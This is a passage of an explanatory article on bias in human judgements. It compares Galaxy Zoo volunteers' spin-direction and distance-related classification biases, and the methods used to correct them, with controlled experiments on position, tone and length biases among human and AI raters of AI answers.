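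| Direction-blind selector | SpArcFiRe | 30,103 | 30,060 | 0.18σ |

The important comparison is between the first and third rows. Volunteers judged the direction in both, but the surplus disappeared when a machine chose the galaxies. At stricter cutoffs, up to 0.9, the imbalance with the blind selector never exceeded 1.7σ.

The second row is harder to explain. It contains the same 62,635 galaxies as the first, so SpArcFiRe should have found nearly the same surplus if the volunteers had the directions right, but it found less than half. Random mistakes could reduce the surplus this much only if the program got more than a quarter of the galaxies wrong. Hayes and colleagues report that it disagreed with volunteers on only 2–5% of the clean galaxies. Fainter galaxies are harder to classify and may account for some of the gap. Selection seems to be the main source of the bias, though perhaps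 not the only one.

Hayes and colleagues did not issue a corrected catalogue. The extra S-wise votes came from "elliptical" and "edge-on" rather than from Z-wise, so rescaling the S-wise and Z-wise votes would not have been enough. A proper correction would have to adjust all the vote shares, galaxy by galaxy, while changing the volunteers' answers as little as possible. They left that to future work.

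### The case for a real asymmetry

A few researchers maintain that part of the surplus is real. Longo had five people judge the direction of galaxies from the same survey, using software that mirrored half of the images at random. This is a good precaution because every galaxy has the same chance of appearing either way round, so neither a selection bias nor a direction bias can favour one direction in the totals. But the software kept no record of which images it had flipped, so nobody could measure the bias afterwards.

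The final sample had 15,158 galaxies. In one sector of the northern sky, Longo found 3,322 spirals of the type Galaxy Zoo calls S-wise and 2,890 of the opposite type, and he reported an overall signal above 5σ. The 5σ figure depends on the choice of sector, which was narrower than in his previous study. When he fitted the whole sample without choosing a sector, the probability of a pattern that strong arising by chance was about 1.5 in 10,000.

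Longo was looking for a dipole, meaning a surplus of one kind in one half of the sky and of the other kind in the opposite half. The usual model gives the chance that a galaxy is Z-wise as

$$P(Z) = M + D\cos\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between the galaxy and the axis of the dipole. $D$ is the strength of the dipole, and $M$ is the overall share of Z-wise galaxies, including any bias that is the same everywhere. Most of the galaxies lie in one half of the sky, which makes $M$ and $D$ hard to tell apart. If every galaxy in a survey lay close to the axis, $\cos\gamma$ would be nearly 1 for all of them, and the survey would measure only the sum $M + D$. A Z-wise share of 52% could then mean a universal surplus ($M = 0.52$, $D = 0$) or a dipole ($M = 0.50$, $D = 0.02$).

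Land and colleagues found that the dipole in Longo's first, smaller sample faded once they also fitted $M$. Patel and Desmond (2024), in *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions*, repeated this test on his larger sample. They got a dipole of 0.020 ± 0.006 with $M$ fixed at one half, but when they fitted $M$ too, the dipole was consistent with zero, and 44% of simulated catalogues without a dipole gave a result at least as extreme. They found no significant dipole in any of the seven public datasets they analysed.

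This does not fully explain away Longo's surplus. His galaxies still split 51.2% to 48.8%, about three standard errors from even, and random mirroring should have prevented the people judging them from causing that imbalance. Patel and Desmond suggest that a small bias in the labels may be responsible but do not show how it could have remained despite the mirroring.

Lior Shamir of Kansas State University has argued in many papers that the asymmetry between S-wise and Z-wise galaxies is real. In *Large-scale asymmetry in the distribution of galaxy spin directions*, Shamir (2023) interprets the Galaxy Zoo mirror experiment as evidence for it. When the images were flipped, the Z-wise share rose from 5.525% to 5.646%, which suggests 2.2% more S-wise than Z-wise galaxies. The fall in the S-wise share suggests 1.5% more. Both estimates come from the same four numbers that gave a real difference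 of 0.11 points above, so the same uncertainty applies.

Shamir calculates probabilities of 0.13 and 0.21 for the two comparisons, neither of which is significant. He then multiplies them to get a combined value of 0.0273, which overstates the evidence. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent results, gives about 0.13. The results are not independent either, because the same galaxies can appear in both, and Shamir concedes that this makes combining them unsound. His argument about sample size is stronger. He calculates that detecting a surplus of 1.4% would take about 56,000 galaxies with known directions, far more than the mirror experiment provided.

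He objects that Hayes and colleagues removed the measurements linked to direction, which he argues would naturally weaken any real asymmetry. This is not convincing, because a selector that cannot distinguish the two kinds of spiral should accept both at the same rate. If the sky contained 2% more S-wise spirals, the selected sample should also contain about 2% more.

*Reanalysis of the spin direction distribution of Galaxy Zoo SDSS spiral galaxies* (McAdam and Shamir, 2023) is more of a challenge. McAdam and Shamir used a simple program, Ganalyzer, to choose the spirals, and ran the more complex SpArcFiRe on the Galaxy Zoo images and their mirror images. The original images gave 69,897 S-wise galaxies and 69,043 Z-wise, a surplus of 1.2%. The mirrored images gave 69,180 and 70,743, a surplus of 2.3% the other way. By the logic of the mirror test, a constant software bias cannot explain this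 reversal. Splitting the numbers as before gives a real S-wise surplus of about 1.7%, roughly three standard errors from zero, and a small software bias towards Z.

That is close to the 1.8% from the volunteers' votes, although both estimates come from the same survey and so share its chance fluctuations. The direction-blind sample of Hayes and colleagues gives a smaller estimate, 0.1% with a standard error of 0.8%. McAdam and Shamir also checked 322 galaxies by eye and found that SpArcFiRe had reversed about 15% of them. They say that their results may not be enough to prove an asymmetry. Mirroring reverses everything already in the image, so it can't distinguish a real surplus from an effect of the telescope or image processing that made one kind of spiral slightly easier to see.

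The latest claims rest on images from the James Webb Space Telescope. *Galaxy spin direction asymmetry in JWST deep fields* (Shamir, 2024) counted 24 clockwise and 10 anticlockwise galaxies in one image. *The distribution of galaxy rotation in JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey* (Shamir, 2025) covered a larger area around it and found 158 clockwise and 105 anticlockwise, with a probability of 0.0007 if both directions were equally likely. Shamir used Ganalyzer for both, and its answers reversed exactly when he mirrored the images, so a preference in the program doesn't explain the asymmetry. But 263 galaxies is a small sample, all from a patch of sky about a fifth of a degree across. Another Webb image, from a part of the sky where Shamir expected no asymmetry, had 19 clockwise galaxies and 21 anticlockwise.

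Shamir also offers an explanation that requires no preferred direction in the universe. Galaxies that rotate in the opposite direction to the Milky Way should look very slightly brighter from Earth, so telescopes may detect more of them. He acknowledges that the known effect is far too weak to produce a surplus of 50%. If he is right about the mechanism, the surplus also comes from a selection effect, but one that occurs before anyone looks at the images.

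Shamir and his critics also disagree about statistics. Shamir objects that Patel and Desmond's method gave an unremarkable result for a catalogue with 70,672 galaxies of one kind and 69,180 of the other, a split that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But their test checks whether the balance varies across the sky, and it is designed to allow for an overall surplus of one kind. Shamir also reports that the method missed asymmetries he had added to the data, whereas Patel and Desmond recovered the dipoles they had put into 300 simulated catalogues.

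Stiskalek and Desmond (2024), in *Symmetry in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy spin directions*, applied the method to another catalogue, from a Japanese telescope in Hawaii, in which Shamir had reported a dipole. They found that the data favoured a model without a dipole by a factor of about 40,000. The factor depends on how strong a dipole one considers possible beforehand, and the catalogue covers too little of the sky to measure a dipole well.

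Others have since looked for a physical explanation. *Cylindrical cosmological simulations with StePS* (2026) describes a simulated universe that repeats along one direction. The clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form had no preferred spin axis, so a universe of that shape would not naturally produce Shamir's result. *Filament-Arm Node Systems (FANS)* (2026), which proposes a new way to look for handedness in the cosmic web, describes the results of searches for a dipole in galaxy spins as mixed.

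The evidence for a dipole is weak, and a uniform surplus of 1% or 2% in the Galaxy Zoo survey is harder to rule out. The dispute has limited bearing on the quality of the volunteers' labels, because even if the whole 0.11-point difference is real, their bias was nearly four times as large.

### Eye or interface

The mirror experiment measured the volunteers' bias but could not show whether it came from the way they see or the design of the website. Land and colleagues support the first explanation with an experiment in which observers looked at a still picture that seems to rotate, and saw clockwise motion for longer than anticlockwise. Nobody had explained that result, and it was unclear whether the same effect would make people favour S-wise galaxies. The website could have caused the bias through the position of the buttons, the symbols on them or the examples in the tutorial, none of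 which change when the galaxy is flipped.

The findings of Hayes and colleagues make it unlikely that volunteers often clicked "S-wise" when they meant "Z-wise", because Z-wise galaxies would then have collected many S-wise votes, and they did not. S-wise arms may be easier to notice in a blurred image, or unsure volunteers may have found the S-wise button more inviting.

Swapping the two spin buttons without changing the images would have helped to separate these explanations, much as researchers swap the order of two AI answers. If the surplus came from a button's position, it would have moved to the Z-wise galaxies, but if it came from how people see the spirals, it would have stayed with the S-wise galaxies. Neither team identified the source of the bias. Land's team considered it beyond the scope of their paper, and Hayes and colleagues thought it "of little astronomical interest".

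## Controlled experiments on raters of AI answers

Swapping the order of two AI answers is the closest equivalent to flipping a picture of a galaxy. The wording of both answers stays the same, so a rater who judges only the answers should prefer the same answer in either order. Experimenters can also change an answer's length or tone and try to keep its facts the same, but it is much harder to be sure that such an edit changes nothing else.

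### Swapping the order

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B with A shown first, and 70 choose A. Another 100 people see B first, and 46 choose B. The first position therefore wins 70% of the time in one group and 46% in the other. Let $b$ be the advantage, in percentage points, of being shown first, and $r$ the advantage of being answer A. Swapping reverses only $r$, so

$$b + r = 70-50 = 20, \qquad b - r = 46-50 = -4.$$

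These are the equations of the mirror experiment, and they give $b = 8$ and $r = 12$. Without position bias, A would win 62% of the time. Adding percentages is an approximation that becomes inaccurate near 0% and 100%, where adding Bradley–Terry scores is better. In this example both methods give 62%.

The direction of order bias is hard to predict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists both primacy (extra weight for what comes first) and recency (extra weight for what comes last) among the biases that could influence raters.

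Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured the effect of answer order with 94 paid participants and pairs of answers to 100 prompts. Each person scored 20 pairs on a slider from 1 to 100. The answers appeared one after the other, in an order balanced across participants, and about half the participants heard them in a computer voice instead of reading them. The second answer scored 2.6 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.7), with no clear difference between reading and listening. This effect is small compared with the median gap of 34 points between the two scores when readers declared a winner, so it would change only close decisions.

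An earlier experiment had less consistent results. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) made 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 questions and paired every two versions in both orders, for 5,280 comparisons. They showed the paired answers side by side to 377 crowd workers, and had 20 experts judge a sample of 200 comparisons. The experts favoured the second answer. Wu and Aji describe the crowd as almost unbiased in their introduction, but report a notable preference for the first answer in their analysis.

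Developers can cancel a position bias without knowing its direction by showing each answer first half the time, so that neither gains an advantage from its position on average. Changing the order doesn't cancel a preference for long answers, because raters favor the long answer in either position. That preference is therefore included in $r$, and the 62% for answer A might reflect its quality, its length or its confident tone.

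### Keeping only the wins that survive

Some evaluators show a judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) describes an AI model comparing two chatbots on 500 cases in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the researchers recorded a tie. The Galaxy Zoo team applied a similar filter to their mirrored images.

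To see what such a rule discards, take 1,000 pairs like the one above and suppose that the two verdicts on each pair are independent. On average the results would be:

| Choice in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer A both times | 378 |
| Answer B both times | 138 |
| First position both times | 322 |
| Second position both times | 162 |

Only 516 pairs remain, and A wins 73% of them, although its share without position bias is 62%. Dropping the other pairs exaggerates the preference for A because the stronger answer is more likely to win twice. Recording those pairs as ties, with half a win for each answer, brings A's share back to 62%.

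The discarded pairs also contain the evidence about position bias. The first position won both times in 160 more pairs than the second did, which is 16% of all pairs, or twice the bias of 8 points. Without position bias, the two counts would be about equal, and all the reversals would come from inconsistency.

*BayesJudge* (2026) showed AI judges each pair of answers in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first in only one, which is an extreme position bias. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second position both times in 68 cases and the first in 38, so most of its reversals could be inconsistency.

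Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order can remove a large share of an AI judge's data. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, and between 24% and 53% of their verdicts flipped. The discarded pairs are mostly close ones, so a reward model trained on the rest would get plenty of easy comparisons and few examples of the subtle differences that are harder to learn. The same test is harder to run on people, who may remember their first choice, so experimenters usually show the two orders to different people.

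Removing a position bias does not always make judgements more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a test that varied the order of the possible scores in AI judges' instructions. Balancing the order clearly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave five chatbots everyday tasks, such as summarising a news article, and told them to sound either cautious or authoritative. Raters did not see this instruction. For other answers, the researchers told the chatbots to use simple or complex language. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, a second scored their quality, and a third rated their tone. The researchers also checked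 a sample of about 300 answers themselves.

The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

| Instruction | Marked by the crowd | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd marked errors in cautious answers at three times the rate it did in authoritative ones. The authors marked errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 authoritative ones, so their rate for cautious answers was about half their rate for authoritative ones. These counts are too small to establish that the authoritative answers were less accurate, but they make it very unlikely that those answers had only a third of the cautious answers' error rate, as the crowd's marks would suggest. Complex language made little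 difference to how many factual errors the crowd marked.

A general impression of an answer may affect how people judge its details. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that belonged to a different request. This mismatch makes an answer less relevant but no less accurate. Raters still marked more factual errors in these answers, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

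Raters who had just gone through a list of possible errors also gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors than those of raters who had not seen the list. Asking raters to check facts before choosing might therefore make their preferences depend more on accuracy, though they would still have to find the mistakes.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people prefer longer answers. Wu and Aji compared correct answers of about 100 words with correct answers of about 50. They converted the judgements into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives an expected score that counts a tie as half a win. The long answers had an expected score against the short ones of 67% with crowd raters and 68% with experts. The crowd also rated long answers with several serious factual errors slightly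 above short correct ones, but the experts did not.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They used an AI model to make a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, and asked it to change nothing else. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The longer version won only 33.7% of the pairs that had a clear winner.

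The two results are compatible if people like information and dislike padding. Cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words probably removes something useful, while stretching an answer without adding information makes it slower to read. Neither experiment separates a preference for length itself from these effects.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests on other features, recruiting 300 people for each. Raters chose the version with more technical jargon 20.9% of the time, and the version with lists or similar structure about 90% of the time. They may be biased towards neat formatting, or they may find lists easier to use.

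The jargon result differs from what people choose in ordinary data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from existing preference datasets, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with more expert content, which would hide a dislike of the terms themselves. Bharadwaj's team offers another possible explanation, that people notice a feature more when it is isolated.

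Raters were split about evenly over answers that agreed with the user. The team used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and edited the answers to validate that opinion. But the raters were reading replies to somebody else, and people may well enjoy flattery more when it is addressed to them. The result therefore can't rule out a bias among chatbot users who rate their own conversations.

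In Broukhim's experiment, one group read the answers and another listened to the same words. The two groups' average scores favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, because many pairs were nearly tied and agreement rose among those with a clearer winner. But the medium's effect on preferences also varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. Longer answers scored higher in both groups, and the effect was somewhat stronger for readers. The team did not edit the length of any answer, so the extra content in longer answers may also account for this.

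### Checking that an edit changed only one thing

Unlike mirroring or swapping, an edit may change the content. If raters prefer the edited version, they may be responding to the feature under study or to another change the editor made by accident.

Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by rewriting each answer twice. An AI model lengthened the original, then shortened the longer version. Raters compared these two rewrites and never saw the original. If the model also corrected spelling whenever it rewrote a text, comparing the original with the longer version would mix the effect of length with the effect of better spelling. Comparing the two rewrites avoids this because both would have the corrected spelling.

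This works for side effects that are the same in both rewrites. If lengthening adds a false claim, or shortening drops a useful warning, the two versions still differ in quality. The rewriting instructions can also introduce a difference. For the jargon test, the instructions for the first rewrite called for terminology suited to a technically proficient audience, and those for the second called for words a non-expert could easily understand. Most raters were presumably not experts in the subjects they read about, so choosing the plainer version was probably reasonable.

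Another safeguard is to have people check the content of both versions. Wu and Aji reviewed all their answers by hand and corrected those that lacked the intended features. Hosking's team needed such a check because they had chatbots write new answers under each instruction rather than edit finished ones, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

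*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving the answer unchanged and adding a marker to it, such as an appeal to authority or popularity. The researchers then tested whether people's quality ratings had stayed the same. If an ordinary test finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that the ratings stayed the same, because the experiment may be too small to detect a change. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin, here 0.30 points on the rating scale. The ratings passed this test for all four kinds of marker. Researchers could also use an equivalence test on rewritten answers, with checkers scoring the accuracy and completeness of both versions.

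The people who check the rewritten answers must not share the bias under study. If Hosking's team had asked the crowd whether the authoritative-sounding answers were as accurate as the others, the crowd would have rated them more accurate. Checking a rewritten answer properly means comparing its claims with reliable sources, which takes much longer than choosing the better of two texts.

### Judgements that change without a reason

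Raters sometimes disagree with themselves as well. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this mostly in two existing datasets, and did not control what the raters saw or in what order. In one dataset, a person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and concluded that in 25 of them the person probably had no real preference. The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they do not show how common such ratings are.

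In the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri's team picked three pairs of requests it considered equivalent and found that a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Comparing average ratings helps separate noise from shared bias. For two requests about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses, 22% of raters gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Some people rated one version higher and some the other, so the differences nearly cancelled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, a similar share of raters (24%) gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and collecting more ratings would not remove that gap.

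The gap is a bias only if the two requests are equally harmful, a judgement one researcher made for all the pairs. But one of the reactor requests was for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was for ways to maximise power output, which could sound less like sabotage. The team also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded requests. The wording had a statistically significant effect in one pair, but 15 people are too few to show how common such effects are.

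The finding that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm labels comes from votes simulated from existing ratings. The team gave each rater an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. They repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group or from one half, and took the majority verdict. Their appendix reports 17 changed labels when the five came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. It is unclear how the 18.6% follows from these counts. The 13-point change in ratings is the difference between the two halves' averages, so removing one half would move the overall average only about half as far. It would help to know how many labels change when a random half of the raters is removed.

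The inconsistency score is questionable because filtering on it could remove some of the more careful raters. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. Someone who distinguishes mild from severe requests about self-harm therefore gets a higher score than someone who rates them all as 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues also propose more direct checks. One is to repeat 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between. This would catch raters whose answers change but miss errors that everyone makes consistently. Another is to show different wordings of the same item to different raters and compare the group averages. This is a controlled experiment much like an order swap, and it needs no extra ratings, but someone has to write equivalent wordings.

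Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit framework but present no data from raters. They expect stress to push raters towards answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If, for example, stress affected 20% of labels and raised the preference for such answers by 15 percentage points in those labels, the overall preference would shift by 3 points, however many labels a company collected.

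The pilot study they plan would measure the emotional style of three versions of one AI model, so it could not show that the raters' condition caused anything. They say a causal test would need rater-level data or controlled experiments, such as comparing ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, and that these experiments would require ethical review.

Evidence on drift is limited. Participants in Broukhim's experiment worked faster as they went on, but their average ratings stayed stable. They rated only about 20 pairs each, and the team had removed anything offensive or distressing. Eckman and colleagues cite a study in which people became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive later in the task, though its design made it impossible to tell why. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing items to each person in a random order. This stops the drift from favouring particular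 items, but if everyone becomes more lenient with time, the ratings will still be too lenient overall.

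## Population statistics: correcting galaxy votes for distance

Mirroring a picture or swapping two answers requires people to judge the items again. Astronomers have also corrected existing votes by using what they know about galaxies in general. A galaxy's distance from Earth doesn't affect whether it has spiral arms. If the share of spirals in the votes falls with distance, and the galaxies are otherwise alike, many of the distant galaxies labeled elliptical must be spirals. This comparison shows roughly how many were mislabeled, though not which ones, and astronomers can adjust the votes accordingly, which they call debiasing.

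### Why distant spirals look smooth

The arms of a distant spiral galaxy blur together because the atmosphere and the telescope spread every point of light into a small spot. When the galaxy is far enough away, the gap between two arms appears narrower than that spot. Bamford and colleagues (2009), in *Galaxy Zoo*, describe such a galaxy as a "fuzzy blob" and call the effect on the votes classification bias.

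The website made the problem harder to notice by scaling the images so that all galaxies appeared about the same size on the screen, without indicating how coarse the originals were. Someone who understood this might have clicked "don't know", but volunteers rarely did. *Galaxy Zoo 1* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2010) attributes the bias to the limits of the survey's images, not to the use of volunteers. Experts looking at the same images would also have missed some of the detail.

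Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider (2018), in *Systematic Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies*, show an extreme case in which more than 95% of volunteers called a galaxy elliptical. It does look elliptical in the ground-based image they saw, but an image from the Hubble Space Telescope, which orbits above the atmosphere, clearly shows spiral arms. Anyone who went by the votes alone would have counted this label among the most reliable in the catalogue.

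Better images shift many votes toward seeing features, as expected. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (Walmsley, Lintott and colleagues, 2021) compared votes on 33,124 galaxies that volunteers had classified twice, first in Galaxy Zoo 2 and later in sharper images from a more sensitive survey. Where volunteers had been divided, the share who saw features typically rose by 13 percentage points. In a sample of the galaxies with the largest increases, the team found that volunteers were correctly reporting detail missing from the older images.

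### Assuming the same mix at every distance

Hubble has photographed only a small part of the sky, so astronomers can't check most galaxies this way. Instead, they compare groups of near and distant galaxies, but a simple comparison would be misleading. A survey can detect faint galaxies only nearby, and it finds most of the brightest ones far away because they are rare. Since the brightest galaxies are mostly elliptical, the share of ellipticals would rise with distance even if every label were right.

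Bamford's team therefore compared galaxies of the same luminosity (the total light they give off) and physical size. They assumed that such galaxies have the same mix of shapes at every distance in the survey. If so, any remaining trend with distance in the votes is classification bias.

We see more distant galaxies as they were longer ago, so the correction assumes that galaxies changed little over the period the survey covers. Most of the galaxies have redshifts between 0.03 and 0.15, a range of about 1.5 billion years, or a tenth of the age of the universe. But Bamford and colleagues cite evidence that the ratio of red to blue galaxies has doubled since a redshift of 1, which would mean an increase of roughly 30% over the period of their survey. Red galaxies are more often elliptical, so the distant groups may really contain somewhat more spirals than the nearby ones. If so, a correction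 that only makes the distant groups match the nearby ones is too small.

The team accepted this risk because they wanted to combine galaxies from different distances, and removing any real change over time also helped with that. As a result, nobody can use the corrected votes to measure how the mix of shapes changed over that period.

The comparison also measures bias only relative to the nearest galaxies, so an error that affects near and distant galaxies equally stays in the votes. The excess of anticlockwise spirals was about the same at every distance, so this method would not have revealed it.

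### Shifting the odds

The first method, which Bamford's team applied to the original Galaxy Zoo, works on the ratio of elliptical to spiral votes:

1. Sort the galaxies into groups by luminosity, physical size and redshift.
2. For each combination of luminosity and size, find the nearest group with at least 30 galaxies, and treat its ratio as correct. Leave out groups close to the limits of what the survey can detect or resolve.
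3. Fit a smooth function to these ratios, which reduces noise and fills gaps.
4. Divide the ratio in each more distant group by the one the function gives for nearby galaxies of the same kind. The result is the group's correction factor, $c$.
5. Divide the ratio for every galaxy in the group by $c$.

With $p_{\text{el}}$ and $p_{\text{sp}}$ for a galaxy's elliptical and spiral vote fractions, the last step is

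$$\left(\frac{p_{\text{el}}}{p_{\text{sp}}}\right)_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{p_{\text{el}}}{p_{\text{sp}}}\right)_{\text{raw}}.$$

One galaxy in the published catalogue received 11 elliptical votes and 7 spiral votes, a ratio of 1.57. Its corrected vote fractions are 20% elliptical and 80% spiral, a ratio of 0.25, so $c$ was about 6. The correction turned a majority for elliptical into a large majority for spiral, although only seven people voted spiral.

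The corrected figure estimates how people would have voted if the galaxy had been close by, using an average for its whole group. The correction would shift a true elliptical in the same group, with the same votes, just as far towards spiral. Lintott and colleagues warn that the corrections are uncertain, especially for individual galaxies.

After the correction, the ratio of ellipticals to spirals stays roughly constant with distance. This is weak evidence that the labels are right, since the method chooses $c$ to make the groups match. The raw votes also contain a pattern that simple blurring doesn't explain. Among galaxies of equal luminosity, the share of spiral votes falls with distance but rises again at the largest distances. Bamford and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have noticed the blur and tried to compensate, or may have mistaken noise for structure. They also suggest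 that the sample may be missing small ellipticals at those distances.

Sharper images provide a more independent check. *Galaxy Morphological Classification Catalogue of the Dark Energy Survey Year 3 data* (Cheng, Conselice and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of 2,862 labels from the original Galaxy Zoo with images from a newer survey. All of these galaxies had passed an 80% cut after correction, and the team found errors in about 2.5% of the labels. The true figure may be higher, because they found the errors by following up labels that a neural network's predictions had put in doubt.

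A few of the errors came from the debiasing itself. The catalogue contains both corrected vote fractions and flags that mark a galaxy as spiral, elliptical or uncertain. The flags use a different estimate of the nearby ratio, which leads to larger corrections. Cheng and colleagues found that their revised labels agreed better with the corrected vote fractions than with the flags. Both versions rest on the same assumption about galaxies, so the choice of estimate was enough to give some galaxies the wrong label.

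### Matching whole distributions

The Galaxy Zoo 2 team still shifted ratios but estimated a separate factor for each pair of answers to a question. The question about the number of spiral arms has six answers, including "can't tell", so it has 15 pairs.

Hart, Bamford and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo*, found that the correction brought the average vote fraction to about the right level but produced too many middling values and too few near 0 and 1. This matters to anyone who selects galaxies by a minimum vote fraction. Suppose half of the nearby galaxies have a "features" fraction of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If the correction gave every distant galaxy a fraction of 0.5, the averages would agree, but a minimum of 0.8 would select half of the nearby galaxies and none of the distant ones.

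The correction's other fault was in questions with several answers. Galaxies with three or more arms still became rarer with distance in the corrected data, because volunteers could make out only one or two of their arms. Two-armed galaxies received about 60% of the votes on arm number, and noise in that large class could be greater than the adjustments to the rare classes.

Hart's team therefore tried to match the whole distribution of vote fractions. For each answer, they sorted galaxies into about 30 groups of similar luminosity and size, then divided each group by distance into slices of at least 50 galaxies. They ranked the galaxies in each slice from lowest to highest vote fraction. Each distant galaxy then received the vote fraction of the galaxy at the same rank in the slice nearest to Earth.

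In one group, a distant galaxy had a "features" fraction of 0.18. That is low, but about 80% of the galaxies in its slice had even lower fractions. In the nearest slice, the galaxy at the same rank, with about 80% below it, had a fraction of 0.65. The distant galaxy's corrected fraction is therefore 0.65. With $F(p)$ for the share of galaxies in a slice whose vote fraction is at most $p$, the rule is to find the corrected value for which

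$$F_{\text{near}}(p_{\text{corrected}})=F_{\text{far}}(p_{\text{raw}}).$$

Here both sides equal 0.8. An astronomer selecting galaxies with a fraction above 0.5 would miss this one before the correction but include it afterwards.

The rule also assumes that distance lowers the vote fractions without changing their order. This is plausible on average, since a galaxy with strong arms should still get more "features" votes than one with faint arms when both are blurred. But chance also affects the order of individual galaxies. With 40 votes, a fraction of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.06, so galaxies with similar fractions can easily swap order. The correction enlarges these chance differences when it spreads a narrow range of low fractions over a much wider one.

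The order of the questions also matters. Before correcting the votes on arm number, Hart and colleagues had to decide which galaxies were spirals, and the raw votes would have excluded many distant ones. They therefore worked down the question tree, using the corrected answers to each question to choose the galaxies for the next. For example, a galaxy might have corrected vote fractions of 0.9 for features, 0.9 for not edge-on and 0.8 for spiral arms. These multiply to 0.65, which is above their threshold of 0.5, so the galaxy is included if at least five people answered the question about its arms.

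The new method was clearly better at keeping the share of galaxies with visible spiral arms constant with distance, though it sometimes corrected too much. Each slice covers a range of distances, and the nearer galaxies in it keep more of their detail, but the method treats the whole slice alike. Hart's team found that this produced too many galaxies with vote fractions near 1. Thinner slices would reduce the problem but contain too few galaxies for a reliable ranking.

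As an alternative, the team fitted smooth curves to the distributions, with shapes that changed gradually with luminosity, size and distance. This avoided the slices, but the curves didn't always fit. For each question the team kept whichever version came closer to the votes on the nearest galaxies.

### Why a fraction of zero stays at zero

Neither method can correct a galaxy for which nobody reported the feature. The first method multiplies the spiral votes by a factor, so zero votes remain zero. In the published catalogue, all 31 volunteers called one galaxy elliptical, and its corrected elliptical fraction is still exactly 1.

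The second method can't distinguish between galaxies tied at zero. Suppose 10 of every 100 nearby galaxies have a "features" fraction of zero, compared with 40 of every 100 distant ones. Presumably about 30 of those 40 lost their features to blurring, but all 40 have the same votes, so the votes don't show which 30 to raise. Hart and colleagues corrected only galaxies for which at least one person had reported the feature, so their corrected votes on spiral arms still contain too many zeros and too few values in the middle.

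Some of the zeros are due to chance. If 5% of people would notice a galaxy's features, the chance that none of 40 volunteers notices them is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. A few hundred votes would almost certainly distinguish such a galaxy from a featureless one. But if the picture shows no trace of a galaxy's arms, more votes won't help, and only a better picture can distinguish it from a true elliptical.

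### Does high agreement remove the bias?

A cautious user might avoid the correction altogether by keeping only galaxies on which nearly everyone agrees. Lintott and colleagues calculated what this would cost in the original Galaxy Zoo:

| Share of votes required | Galaxies left without a label | Mislabelled galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 19% |
| 60% | 33% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 3% |
| 95% | 88% | 0% |

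Requiring strict agreement discards most of the sample, and the zero in the last row is poor evidence that the remaining labels are right. The galaxy in the Hubble image is a counterexample. The last column counts a galaxy as mislabelled only if the correction turns it from an elliptical into a spiral. At the 95% level, this means going from at least 95% elliptical to at least 95% spiral, which would take a correction factor of at least 361. At the 80% level, the factor would have to be at least 16.

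Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider measured the bias without relying on the correction. They grouped galaxies of similar luminosity, physical size and redshift, then split each group into slices by image sharpness, defined as the galaxy's apparent size divided by the width of the blur. If the labels are unbiased, the share of spirals should be the same in every slice of a group. They used the sharpest slice as the reference because it should have the best labels.

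Their measure, $L$, is the typical difference between the share of a label in a slice and its share in the sharpest slice of the same group. To calculate it, one squares all the differences, averages them and takes the square root:

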